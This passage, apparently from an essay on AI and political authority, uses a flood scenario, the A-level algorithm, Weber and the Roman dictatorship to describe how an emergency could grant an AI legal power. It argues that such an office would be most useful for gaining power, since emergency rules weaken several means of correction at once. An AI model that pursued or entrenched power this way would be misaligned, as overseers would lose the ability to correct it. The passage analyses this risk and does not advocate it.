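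An emergency can bring an AI into office without a popular leader. The A-level algorithm got its task because the normal method had suddenly become impossible. In a flood, a city might let an AI assign places in shelters, requisition buses and close roads, with no time for public debate or long tests. Many people would comply because they were frightened or because the instructions made sense, which is not obedience in Weber's sense. Others might comply because they believed emergency law entitled the system to give orders. The system would hold legal authority over this second group.

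An office would be most useful for gaining power during an emergency. Emergency rules can widen an AI's jurisdiction, suspend appeals and release money, weakening several means of correction at once. An expiry date helps, as it did in Rome, where a dictator could serve for no more than six months. But the date restores the old order only if the old staff can return to work. If a city dismissed its emergency planners during a three-week flood, its council would probably extend the AI's powers on the day they were due to end.
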